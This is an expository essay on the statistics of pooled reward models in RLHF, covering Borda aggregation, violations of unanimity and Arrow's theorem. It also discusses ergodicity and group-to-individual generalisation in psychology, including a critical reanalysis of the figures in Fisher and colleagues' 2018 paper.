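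Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled (Borda) order matches the order of average rewards if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, except for some unusual distributions. They also construct a case in which the majority agrees with the average reward on every pair of responses, but the Borda order still differs from the order of average rewards. In general, no method can recover the order of average rewards from anonymous preference data.

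They treat only some departures from the average as defects. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so the pooled model underweights the few people to whom the information matters a lot. But they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### The result depends on the other responses

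A response's Borda count is its win rate against a randomly drawn alternative, so it depends on which alternatives developers include and how often. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of people. Type A gives response 1 a reward of 6 and response 2 a reward of 1, while type B gives them 3 and 9. Response 2 wins 50.2% of comparisons with response 1, so the pooled model ranks it first.

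If we add a response 3, to which both types give a reward of 2, response 1 beats it 86% of the time because both types prefer response 1. Response 2 beats it only 63% of the time because type A usually picks response 3 instead. If all pairs come up equally often, response 1 now has the better overall record and the pooled model ranks it first, even though neither type has changed its preference between responses 1 and 2.

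This also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note of Borda elections in general. If people of type B always picked response 3 over response 1, even though they prefer response 1, then response 2, their favourite, would rank first again.

More data doesn't solve the problem. If everyone shared the same rewards and followed the Bradley–Terry model, the problem wouldn't arise, because the fit would recover those rewards from any mix of comparisons that linked all the responses.

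To see how often the mix of sampled answers might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They divided respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's rewards from the share of its members who chose each answer. For 306 questions (20%), they found a different mix of answers that would change the Borda ranking produced by an even mix. The top answer could change in 136 of these. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

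One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward.

These are survey answers rather than comparisons of chatbot responses, and the analysis treats each political group as a single chooser. The search looked for the most damaging mix of alternatives, so 20% is the share of rankings that could change, not the share that would change in ordinary use. For the other 80%, no mix changed the order. Shirali and colleagues also report that the Borda and average-reward rankings agree for most questions, possibly because the groups often answered similarly.

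### Can a pooled model contradict everyone?

Economists' representative consumer can prefer a situation that makes every real consumer worse off. A pooled reward model can't do the equivalent if it can give any score to any response and the same judges compare every response against the same alternatives. If everyone gives response A a higher reward than response B, each person is more likely to pick A over any given alternative than to pick B over it. A therefore has the higher win rate and gets the higher score.

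This guarantee no longer holds when different people compare different pairs of responses. Suppose Ana gives responses A, B and C rewards of 0, −1 and 2, while Ben gives them 3, 2 and 0. Both prefer A to B. But if Ana only compares A with C, and Ben only compares B with C, Ana picks A over C 12% of the time and Ben picks B over C 88% of the time. The pooled model then puts A 2 points below C and B 2 points above C, so B ends up 4 points ahead of A. Randomly assigning comparisons to annotators would prevent this reversal in a large enough dataset. The reversal could happen more easily when people write their own prompts, as they did in PRISM.

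Restricting the reward model can also break the guarantee. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that such a model, fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss or a wide range of other losses, can reverse a unanimous preference even when everybody ranks every response.

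To illustrate their construction, suppose three responses have detail and warmth values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty percent of people like both features equally, with weights of 1 and 1, so they rank the responses in that order. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth, with weights of −1 and 0, so they rank them in reverse. If everyone always picks the response they rank higher, the best pooled fit has a weight of about 0.27 on detail and 0 on warmth.

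Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, and the third one's copy is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed, losing 0.5 units of detail for each unit of warmth it gains. For each unit of added warmth, the majority gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the minority also gains 0.5 because it dislikes detail, but the pooled model's score falls by 0.14. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they barely affect the fitted weights, so the model ranks the third response's copy below the original even though everyone prefers the copy.

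The reversal adds very little to the model's training loss, because the two responses are almost identical and so are their scores. The large differences on which people disagree mostly determine the weights. But the same weights apply to responses that the annotators never saw. A policy that kept trading warmth for detail in the same ratio would get higher and higher scores while becoming worse for both groups.

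A more flexible model may not solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so when unanimity fails, a response can score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. They think unanimity matters more in this setting because a few principles rank a pair of responses the same way more often than many people do.

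They also show that linear models can respect unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the data contain comparisons in every direction of the feature space equally often and the differences are all the same size. This suggests choosing comparisons more carefully while keeping the usual loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the fitting method and reports fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model on artificial and real data.

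The impossibility proofs rely on carefully built examples, so they don't show how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. The linear case also assumes that developers keep the features fixed and train only the final layer, but they often train the rest of the network too.

### What Arrow's theorem covers

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites a more general result, Arrow's impossibility theorem, to argue that combining diverse preferences into one reward signal always requires value choices.

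Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more alternatives and return a single ranking for the group. He proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

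The Borda count satisfies every condition except the one about A and B alone, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The example in which response 3 changed the order of responses 1 and 2 shows how a pooled model violates it. Arrow's theorem implies that any rule of this kind must violate at least one of the conditions. The violation doesn't imply that the resulting ranking is bad, or that it matches nobody.

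The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. Averaging people's rewards uses the strength of their preferences as well, and which of two responses has the higher average doesn't depend on any third response. But averaging requires rewards that we can meaningfully compare between people, and choices alone may not provide them.

Gârbacea concedes that the formal conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF and uses the theorem only to motivate the claim that no aggregation is value-neutral. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats such results as warnings, not as proofs about RLHF. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a practically unlimited range of responses and changes as developers collect more data. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, take the theorem as a reason to choose the voting rule deliberately,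 and design loss functions that approximate rules other than Borda.

The claim about value-neutrality is reasonable, but it applies to far more than pooled reward models. If each user can have a different answer, nobody needs a group ranking, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. But a developer who has to give everyone the same answer must decide how to combine their preferences, even with a perfect model of each person.

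Gârbacea has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on a theorem. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a single model will tend towards directness. Someone in that minority who is also in the minority on formality, detail and style will get an assistant that suits them badly on all four.

### Why pooled models work anyway

Developers have built very successful assistants with pooled reward models, which is surprising given how many voting axioms these models fail. Xiao and colleagues try to explain this success. They focus on the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Borda elections don't always rank the Condorcet winner first, so a pooled model may not give it the highest score.

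They explain that in practice each comparison usually has only one label, so the recorded share for a pair is either 0% or 100%. If every pair has a label, a response's average win rate is then the fraction of its opponents that it beat. Ranking candidates by the number of opponents they beat is called the Copeland rule, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first. For datasets with several labels per comparison, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which has the same effect.

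The mathematics is right, but with one label per pair the "majority" is a single annotator. Suppose 60% of the population prefer one response to each of nine alternatives. If a different, randomly chosen person judges each pair, that response has only a 1% chance of winning all nine comparisons. The model would rank the responses according to these labels, which might not reflect what most people want. A large reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so it probably averages over annotators even when each pair has only one label, which would bring its ranking back towards the Borda count.

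A simpler explanation is that people often agree, or disagree in ways that have little effect on the ranking. Shirali and colleagues tested this with the language model Llama-3-8B. They replaced the labels in the HH-RLHF dataset with choices by three simulated types designed to disagree, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model fitted to the anonymous choices ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward. With labels on which all three types agreed, the figure rose to 93.9%. However, the average reward needn't match any one type's reward.

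## Ergodicity and when facts about a group hold for its members

A process is ergodic if statistics taken across people at one time equal those taken over time within each person. If the process behind annotators' choices is ergodic and seven in ten of them pick response A today, then any one of them would pick A about seven times in ten. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, trace the concept to thermodynamics. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable, so following one for long enough gives the same averages as a snapshot of them all. Peter Molenaar brought the idea to psychology, and in a 2004 manifesto he argued that the field had studied differences between people and neglected the individual.

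### Down a column and along a row

Suppose four people each rate one answer a day, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Ben | 80 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Cleo | 40 | 70 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Dan | 70 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A researcher who questions everyone on Monday reads down the first column, and one who follows Ana all week reads along the first row. Both find an average of 60 and the same spread of scores. (Ergodicity is really about very large numbers of people and occasions. In a table this small, the match has to be arranged.)

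*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2021) describes the same check on a spreadsheet of 100 people by 100 days, and notes that correlations must match too. If exercise were ergodic, the correlation between intending to exercise and exercising would be the same across 100 people on one day as across one person's 100 days.

Molenaar drew two conditions from the ergodic theorems of mathematics. The first is homogeneity: everyone follows the same process, with the same average, the same spread and the same dependence of today's value on yesterday's. The second is stationarity: each person's process keeps those properties over time. Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person structures*, write the result for normally distributed measurements as

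μᵢ = μₜ and Σᵢ = Σₜ, for every person i and every occasion t.

Here μᵢ and Σᵢ are the means and covariances over one person's occasions, and μₜ and Σₜ are those over all the people on one occasion.

Rearranging the sixteen ratings in the table can break either condition alone. If Ana gives 40 every day, Ben 50, Cleo 70 and Dan 80, nobody changes, so stationarity holds, and every column still averages 60. But the rows average 40, 50, 70 and 80, so no one's average matches the group's. If everyone instead gives 40 on Monday, 50 on Tuesday, 70 on Wednesday and 80 on Thursday, all four people follow the same process and every row averages 60, but a researcher who collected ratings only on Monday would see four people rating everything 40.

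Hamaker and Schuurman give more realistic cases. Someone learning calculus is probably more frustrated in the first weeks than later, so their frustration isn't stationary. Homogeneity fails among schoolchildren when a feeling of control leads some to try harder and others to relax. It can also fail when people all react in the same way and differ only in their averages. In another of their examples, each person feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious in general, so alcohol would be associated with more anxiety in a survey on a single evening.

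Definitions of ergodicity vary in strictness. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* distinguishes a strict version, in which every person has the same distribution on every occasion, from a weak one, in which each person's distribution across all occasions need only match the distribution across all people on each occasion. Under the weak version, Ana could be erratic on Mondays and Ben on Tuesdays, as long as such differences evened out across people and days.

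### A reversal in ratings

Differences in people's averages can reverse a group result. Suppose Ana asks quick questions and scores strictly, Cleo asks for long reports and scores generously, and Ben is in between. Each scores three answers.

| | Shortest answer | Middle answer | Longest answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 words: 45 | 200 words: 40 | 300 words: 35 | 40 |
| Ben | 300 words: 65 | 400 words: 60 | 500 words: 55 | 60 |
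| Cleo | 500 words: 85 | 600 words: 80 | 700 words: 75 | 80 |

Each rater's score falls by 5 points for every extra 100 words. But a straight line fitted to all nine scores, without regard to who gave them, rises by 7 points per 100 words.

The slope of a fitted line is the sum of the products of the length and score deviations, divided by the sum of the squared length deviations. Both sums split into a part between raters and a part within them. With length in hundreds of words, the raters' averages contribute 240 to the first sum and 24 to the second, while the differences within each rater's answers contribute −30 and 6. So

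pooled slope = (240 − 30) / (24 + 6) = 7.

The slope between raters is 240/24, or +10, and the slope within them is −30/6, or −5. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the two, with 80% of the weight on the +10 because most of the variation in length is between raters. *Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data* explains that covariances across people at one time always combine between-person and within-person parts, and that a single cross-section can't separate them.

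A developer who fitted a reward model to these scores and trained an assistant on it would get longer and longer answers, which all three raters would like less and less. If the developer knew which rater gave each score, they could easily correct this by subtracting each rater's average before fitting, which gives a slope of −5. Without that information, the nine scores could equally have come from people who all like long answers.

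### What comparisons remove

Most preference data consist of comparisons, and these get rid of this particular reversal. If a rater's score is a personal baseline b plus a slope s times the length L, the difference between two scores from the same rater is

(b + sL₁) − (b + sL₂) = s(L₁ − L₂).

The baseline cancels for the same reason that adding ten points to every reward leaves a Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged. A bad mood that lowers both scores equally also cancels. In the example, each rater can compare three pairs of their own answers, and the shorter answer wins all nine comparisons.

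This works only if both scores come from the same person. A developer who compared one rater's scores with another's would have 25 pairs in which the answers differ in length, and the longer answer would have the higher score in all 25.

Differences in slope don't cancel. Suppose 100 extra words change the log-odds of choosing an answer by −0.5 for Ana and Ben and by +2 for Cleo. Given two answers that differ by 100 words, Ana and Ben pick the longer one 38% of the time and Cleo picks it 88% of the time, so it wins about 55% of their choices overall. The pooled model gives the longer answer an advantage of 0.18 in log-odds, although two of the three raters prefer the shorter one. If all three disliked length to different degrees, a model with length as its only feature would get the direction right. With more features, or with different people judging different pairs, even a unanimous preference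 can disappear, as in the earlier examples of contradicted unanimity.

Even a model fitted to one person can misdescribe them if their preferences change over time. Heino and colleagues imagine 100 days of data in which two variables have a strong positive relation for 50 days and a strong negative one for the next 50, so that the average relation may be zero. Similarly, suppose a rater has a gap of +1 in favour of longer answers for 50 comparisons and −1 for the next 50. They pick the longer answer 73% of the time and then 27% of the time, and a person-specific model fitted to all 100 comparisons has a gap of 0. That model is wrong about the rater in every comparison, just as the pooled model was wrong about Ana and Ben when they had opposite tastes. Whether annotators' preferences actually change like this is an empirical question.

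### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

The reversal in the ratings is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation in combined data has the opposite sign within each group. Here each group is one person's ratings, but the paradox can also occur without repeated measurements, such as in a single survey of several hospitals. Ergodicity can fail without a reversal, as it did when four people gave constant ratings of 40, 50, 70 and 80.

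Typing speed is a standard example of Simpson's paradox. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, found similar reversals in the relationship between brain activity and behaviour in over 4,000 young people.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of taking a fact about a group for a fact about its members. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, give the example that if 20% of adults smoke, it doesn't follow that each adult smokes 20% of the time. Reading a pooled probability of 70% as each annotator's own probability is the same mistake, even if the figure happens to be right for everyone in the population. Hamaker and Hoekstra also warn that a change in wording can introduce the fallacy, as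 when a researcher measures "adolescents" and then explains the result by what "the adolescent" feels. Going from data on what people prefer to claims about what "the user" prefers is a similar switch.

### The same word in economics and reinforcement learning

In economics, the physicist Ole Peters uses ergodicity to criticise decisions based on expected values. The issue is how to average over one person's possible outcomes, so it would arise even if everyone were identical. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses an example that Peters published with Murray Gell-Mann. A player starts with $100 and stakes all their money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so the expected value grows by 5% a round.

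After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but only one of them leaves the player ahead. One head and one tail multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and in a long game heads and tails come up about equally often. After 100 rounds the expected value is about $13,000, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents left. A few lucky sequences account for nearly all of the average.

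Baumann and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, which usually maximises the expected reward over many possible runs. They describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes, on average, only 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

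Reinforcement-learning researchers also call an environment ergodic if, roughly, the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't get stuck in a cycle. An environment can lack this property and still have ergodic rewards. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), gives the example of an agent that stays in its first state forever and earns one point at every step. The average reward over many runs still equals the average over one long run.

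None of this bears directly on whether a reward model matches an annotator. RLHF maximises expected reward over the responses a policy might write, and would do so even if one person had supplied all the data. One of Baumann and colleagues' cases is closer to this problem. If the delivery robot might end up in a small town or a big city, a policy that is best for the average of the two may be best in neither. Annotators can differ in a lasting way, as the two places do, so averaging over annotators has a similar drawback.

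### Does a group result need ergodicity to apply to a person?

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that psychological processes are often ergodic, but researchers disagree about what follows from this. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) take the strict view that, except on rare occasions, analyses of differences between people provide no information about the individual, and researchers have to study how each person varies over time instead. Hunter, Fisher and Geier (2024) support this view in *What ergodicity means for you* with simulations in which within-person processes are independent of between-person differences.

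Jana Uher, another critic of group statistics, holds that variation between people is not a reliable guide to variation within them. In *Statistics is not measurement*, Uher (2025) lists non-ergodicity among the features that distinguish psychology's subject matter from that of physics. In *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, written with other psychologists, Uher still wants researchers to reach general conclusions, but by studying individuals case by case and then looking for what the cases have in common.

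In a short letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried (2019) dispute the claim by Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus that group findings generalise to individuals "only" if the process is ergodic. They argue that ergodicity guarantees the inference, but that other things can justify it too.

The rating example shows that they are right about the logic. The raters' averages differ, so the process isn't ergodic. But once we subtract those averages, the slope of −5 that we get from all nine scores is also Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's. Voelkle and colleagues call this conditional equivalence: group-level and person-level results agree once researchers control for named sources of difference. They divide a model's parameters into common ones, θc, and ones unique to the person's or the group's data, θu, and require that

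θᵢc | θᵢu = θₜc | θₜu.

In the example, the slope is the common parameter and the baselines are the unique ones. A pairwise comparison controls for the baselines by design, so no one has to estimate them.

To test for conditional equivalence, Voelkle and colleagues compare one person's record over time with everyone else's data from a single occasion. They fit one model that forces the common parameters to be equal in both datasets and another that lets them differ, then use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the second fits significantly better. They tried this on simulated data for 100 people on 80 occasions, which gives 8,000 combinations of person and occasion. When the process was ergodic, 99.6% of the combinations showed no significant difference. They then broke ergodicity in four ways and controlled for each.

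| What broke ergodicity | No significant difference, before controlling | After controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Each value depends on the previous one | 85% | 99% |
| Two groups differ in how much they vary | 63% | 99% |
| Everyone's average rises steadily | 10% | 99% |
| Everyone's average follows a 30-day cycle | 85% | 98% |

Voelkle and colleagues knew what to control for in their simulations. They also analyzed real ratings of attentiveness from 101 young adults over 100 sessions. At first, the person's results matched the group's in only two of the 10,100 combinations of person and session. After several adjustments, they matched in a little over half, which Voelkle and colleagues call a glass half full or half empty. One woman's results never matched the group's, while another's almost always did.

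A non-significant difference between two sets of parameters doesn't prove that they are equal, since the data may be too sparse to reveal a difference. Adding controls is also useful only up to a point. Voelkle and colleagues note that everyone in a sample is genetically distinct, so controlling for people's genes would "explain" every difference between them and make the test meaningless. A reward model with enough annotator-level controls would similarly become a collection of person-specific models. Adolf and Fried concede that whether conditional inferences stay meaningful depends on the phenomenon, the population and the time span.

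Some cases fall between complete heterogeneity and ergodicity. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which people may differ and change in any way, but the questionnaire works identically for everyone at all times. Two equally agreeable people would then give the same answers, apart from random error. In daily self-ratings from three students over 90 days, a weaker version of this condition fitted best. Answers to each question tracked the underlying trait equally strongly in all three students, but the students had different baselines. The raters in the length example likewise share a slope but have different baselines.

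### What randomisation can and can't do

Adolf and Fried's other route is randomisation. In a drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups differ only by accident in everything else, and the difference in their outcomes estimates the drug's average effect. Adolf and Fried accept this as an effect within "the average" person if the effect is stable over time. If a developer randomised the length of the answers each of our three raters saw, the strict marker would no longer get the short answers, and the slope across raters would be about −5.

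A group's average may still describe none of its members. If length were worth −5 points to Ana and Ben and +10 to Cleo, a large randomised experiment would find an average effect of 0, which is true of none of them. Even the average is harder to estimate from comparison data. When pairs are randomly assigned to annotators, the pooled model estimates the share of people's choices that go to each response, but attenuation still usually shrinks the gap it infers between the responses from that share.

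### How much a share of choices reveals

A group result that is a simple share does contain some information about individuals, even without assuming ergodicity. If a random sample of people pick response A 95% of the time, their individual probabilities of picking A must average about 95%, however much they differ. At most one in ten of them can then lean towards B, because a larger minority would bring the average below 95% even if everyone else were certain to pick A.

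The guarantee weakens quickly as people disagree more. With a share of 70%, almost six in ten people could lean slightly towards B while the rest always picked A. We also can't tell from the share which people lean towards B, or whether they still will next month.

A single cross-section gives no comparable guarantee about relations between variables, such as length and score, because differences between people can shift the group's relation by any amount in either direction. Molenaar's argument is largely about such relations, where it is much harder to dispute. Voelkle and colleagues agree that individuals' patterns rarely match the group's, but they deny that this makes the two unrelated. Simulations by Hunter and colleagues show that the two can be independent, but they don't show that this is usually the case.

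Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, accept that researchers generally can't apply a statistical result about differences between people directly to what happens within one person, or the reverse, but they propose using group data indirectly. A theory of what happens within a person also predicts how people should differ from one another, so group data can be evidence against it. For example, researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people, although the disease develops within each smoker. For reward models, this means pooled choices could rule out some accounts of how individuals choose without establishing what any individual prefers.

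### A test on preference data

Molenaar and Uher would presumably ask for different things from preference data. By Molenaar's standard, a pooled model describes its annotators only if a model fitted to each person's comparisons alone has the same parameters and keeps them over time. One annotator with reliably different preferences would refute the claim of ergodicity. Uher would also start with the individual models, and would accept a general conclusion only if it came from comparing them.

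Adolf and Fried would let a developer first control for some differences, such as a habit of picking whichever response is on the left, the subjects people ask about, or odd behaviour in a first session. If the remaining parameters, such as the weights on length and warmth, then matched in the pooled data and each person's own data, the pooled weights would describe individuals in those respects. Voelkle and colleagues would also want to know how often the parameters matched, because a model that fits 90% of combinations of people and occasions is very different from one that fits 10%.

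Either test needs a long series of comparisons from each person, with a record of who made each choice and when. With short series, almost everyone passes. Raj used about 19 PRISM comparisons per participant. If each were a choice between a longer and a shorter answer, the estimate of how often a participant picks the longer one would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Someone who picks it 70% of the time would then be hard to distinguish from someone who picks it half the time, and both might seem to match the pooled model. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 comparisons per person. For a fair test, the two sides would also need to agree beforehand on how large a difference matters.

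## How far individuals depart from their group in measured data

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) tests how well group results describe individuals by reanalysing six datasets with dozens or hundreds of measurements of each person. The data show large differences between people, but the paper's best-known result, that individuals vary two to four times as much as groups, compares two different things.

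### Six datasets, cut two ways

In the first dataset, 78 people rated their moods and behaviour on a slider from 0 to 100, four times a day for 30 days. Of these, 43 had generalised anxiety disorder or major depression and 35 were healthy. The second has recordings of heart rate and breathing during sleep from 69 people, most of them with post-traumatic stress or panic disorder. The third has daily ratings from 83 people with personality disorders. The fourth and fifth come from treatment trials in which 63 and 64 people, respectively, rated their moods up to ten times a day for six days before treatment began. The sixth has 535 Dutch volunteers who filled in a diary three times a day for a month.

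Fisher and colleagues used the same data to calculate the correlation between two measures both across people and within each person. In the first dataset, they drew 78 of each person's answers at random. Everyone's first drawn answer made one cross-section of 78 people, everyone's second made another, and so on up to 78 cross-sections. They calculated the correlation once for each cross-section and once for each person, using that person's full series of about 130 answers. The other datasets needed small adjustments because people had given different numbers of answers.

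| Dataset | Measures | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depressed mood and anhedonia (loss of pleasure) | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 1 | Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 2 | Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| 3 | Positive and negative feelings | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Positive and negative feelings | −0.26 | −0.33 |
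| 5 | Positive and negative feelings | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| 6 | Positive and negative feelings, calm kinds | −0.66 | −0.46 |
| 6 | Positive and negative feelings, excited kinds | −0.43 | −0.39 |

They count four of the nine pairs as agreeing: the three pairs in datasets 3, 4 and 5, and the last pair. The heart rate pair also appears to agree, but its average within-person correlation fell to −0.18 once they removed the carry-over from one measurement to the next.

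The largest gaps are in the first dataset, probably because patients and healthy people differ a lot in the symptoms it measures. (The second dataset also includes both, but they didn't differ noticeably in heart rate or its variation.) Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, explains that a correlation across people is a weighted sum of a between-person and a within-person correlation. If bₓ and b_y are the shares of each measure's variance that lie between people, then

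r across people = √(bₓ b_y) · r between + √((1 − bₓ)(1 − b_y)) · r within.

Suppose 60% of the variance in both depressed mood and anhedonia lies between people. The pooled correlation then weights the between-person correlation by 0.6 and the within-person correlation by 0.4. A within-person correlation of 0.47 contributes 0.19, so the between-person correlation has to be about 0.94 for the pooled correlation to reach 0.75. This calculation treats the average of the individual correlations as the within-person correlation, which is only roughly right. A high between-person correlation is plausible because patients have more of both symptoms than healthy people do.

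The weights don't have to add up to 1. If 80% of the variance in one measure lies between people but 20% in the other, both weights are 0.4. Two correlations of 0.5 then combine to 0.4 across people, lower than either.

### Checking the ratios

Fisher and colleagues also compared the average and spread of 15 single measures across people and across occasions. The averages agreed to within 7% for 14 of the measures, but arithmetic nearly guarantees this. If everyone answers on every occasion, the average of the people's averages and the average of the occasions' averages both equal the average of all the answers. They would agree even if one person always scored 0 and another always scored 100.

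For depressed mood, the standard deviation was 22.01 for individuals and 2.77 for groups, a ratio of 7.95. Across the 15 measures, the ratio ranged from 3.79 to 13.20 and averaged 7.85.

The paper doesn't explain how the group figures were calculated, but 2.77 is about right for the spread of the group's average from one occasion to the next. Averaging 78 independent scores divides the spread by √78, or about 8.8, which would reduce 22.01 to 2.5. The 2.77 can't be the spread of people's scores on one occasion, because about two-thirds of the participants would then fall between 27 and 33 on a 100-point scale, in a sample where about half had an anxiety or depressive disorder and the rest were healthy.

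The match is even closer in the third dataset, where √83 is 9.1 and the reported ratios are 9.25 and 9.14. It is much looser in the fourth and fifth, where the square roots are between 7 and 8. The ratios are 13.20 and 10.11 in one of these datasets and 4.43 and 3.79 in the other.

The individual figures are also ambiguous, and neither possible reading shows that individuals are eight times as variable as groups. The figures could be the typical spread of one person's scores or the spread of different people's averages. In the first case, ergodic data, in which everyone follows the same unchanging process, would also give a ratio near √n. In the second case, ergodic data would give a ratio of about 1 or less, so a ratio of 8 would show that people differ in their average mood, which few people dispute.

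The two-to-four figure has a similar problem. It is the spread of the individual correlations divided by the spread of the cross-sectional ones. For depressed mood and anhedonia, these spreads were 0.23 and 0.07. (They are standard deviations, although the abstract calls them variances. The ratios of the variances would run from about 4 to 16.) Every cross-section contains the same people, so the second spread mostly reflects how precisely a sample of that size can estimate the group's correlation, not how much people differ.

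The usual formula for the standard error of a correlation, (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), gives 0.05 for the correlation of 0.75 between depressed mood and anhedonia among 78 people, not far from the observed 0.07. For fear and avoidance it gives 0.09, and the observed figure is 0.11. With 7,800 similar people, the formula would give 0.005 for depressed mood and anhedonia, and the ratio would be over 40 even though individuals varied no more than before.

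The group data give a range that should contain 99.7% of the correlations in other cross-sections. Fisher and colleagues find it alarming that only 68% of individual correlations fall within this range, but the range does not predict correlations in individuals.

Hamaker and Ryan criticised the paper, and its authors responded in *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN*. The reply's subtitle refers to "temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates", which describes the group spreads well. Researchers still cite the original figure. For example, Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*, repeat that individuals' variance was two to four times that of the samples they belonged to.

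### How much people differ after allowing for sampling error

A better question is how much of the spread in individual correlations reflects lasting differences between people. Some of it must be sampling error, because each correlation comes from a limited number of answers. Schneider and Junghaenel (2022) point out that researchers who calculate such figures for each person usually treat this error as zero. A rough correction subtracts the expected error variance:

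variance of true correlations ≈ observed variance − (1 − r²)² / (n − 1),

where r is the average individual correlation and n is the number of answers per person. The formula assumes independent answers, so it is safer to use the results from which Fisher and colleagues had removed the carry-over. For depressed mood and anhedonia, the average is then 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.22. With 130 answers per person, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.07. Since 0.22² − 0.07² is about 0.043, the remaining standard deviation is 0.21.

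| Dataset and measures | Observed spread | Expected from sampling error | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: depressed mood and anhedonia | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1: depressed mood and worry | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 1: fear and avoidance | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 2: heart rate and its variation | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 3: positive and negative feelings | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4: positive and negative feelings | 0.24 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.17–0.21 |
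| 5: positive and negative feelings | 0.19 | 0.09–0.13 | 0.14–0.17 |
| 6: calm kinds | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6: excited kinds | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The ranges for datasets 4 and 5 cover 30 to 60 answers per person. With 30 answers, sampling error would explain almost half of the variance. In the other datasets, it explains between 6% and 24%, so most of the variance remains.

These estimates are uncertain. Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026), in *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity*, warn that researchers tend to neglect the uncertainty in summaries of how much people differ. With 78 people, a standard deviation could easily be off by 15%. Some of the remaining spread may also come from the slider, because someone who almost never feels afraid will rate their fear at zero nearly every time, and those ratings can't correlate strongly with anything.

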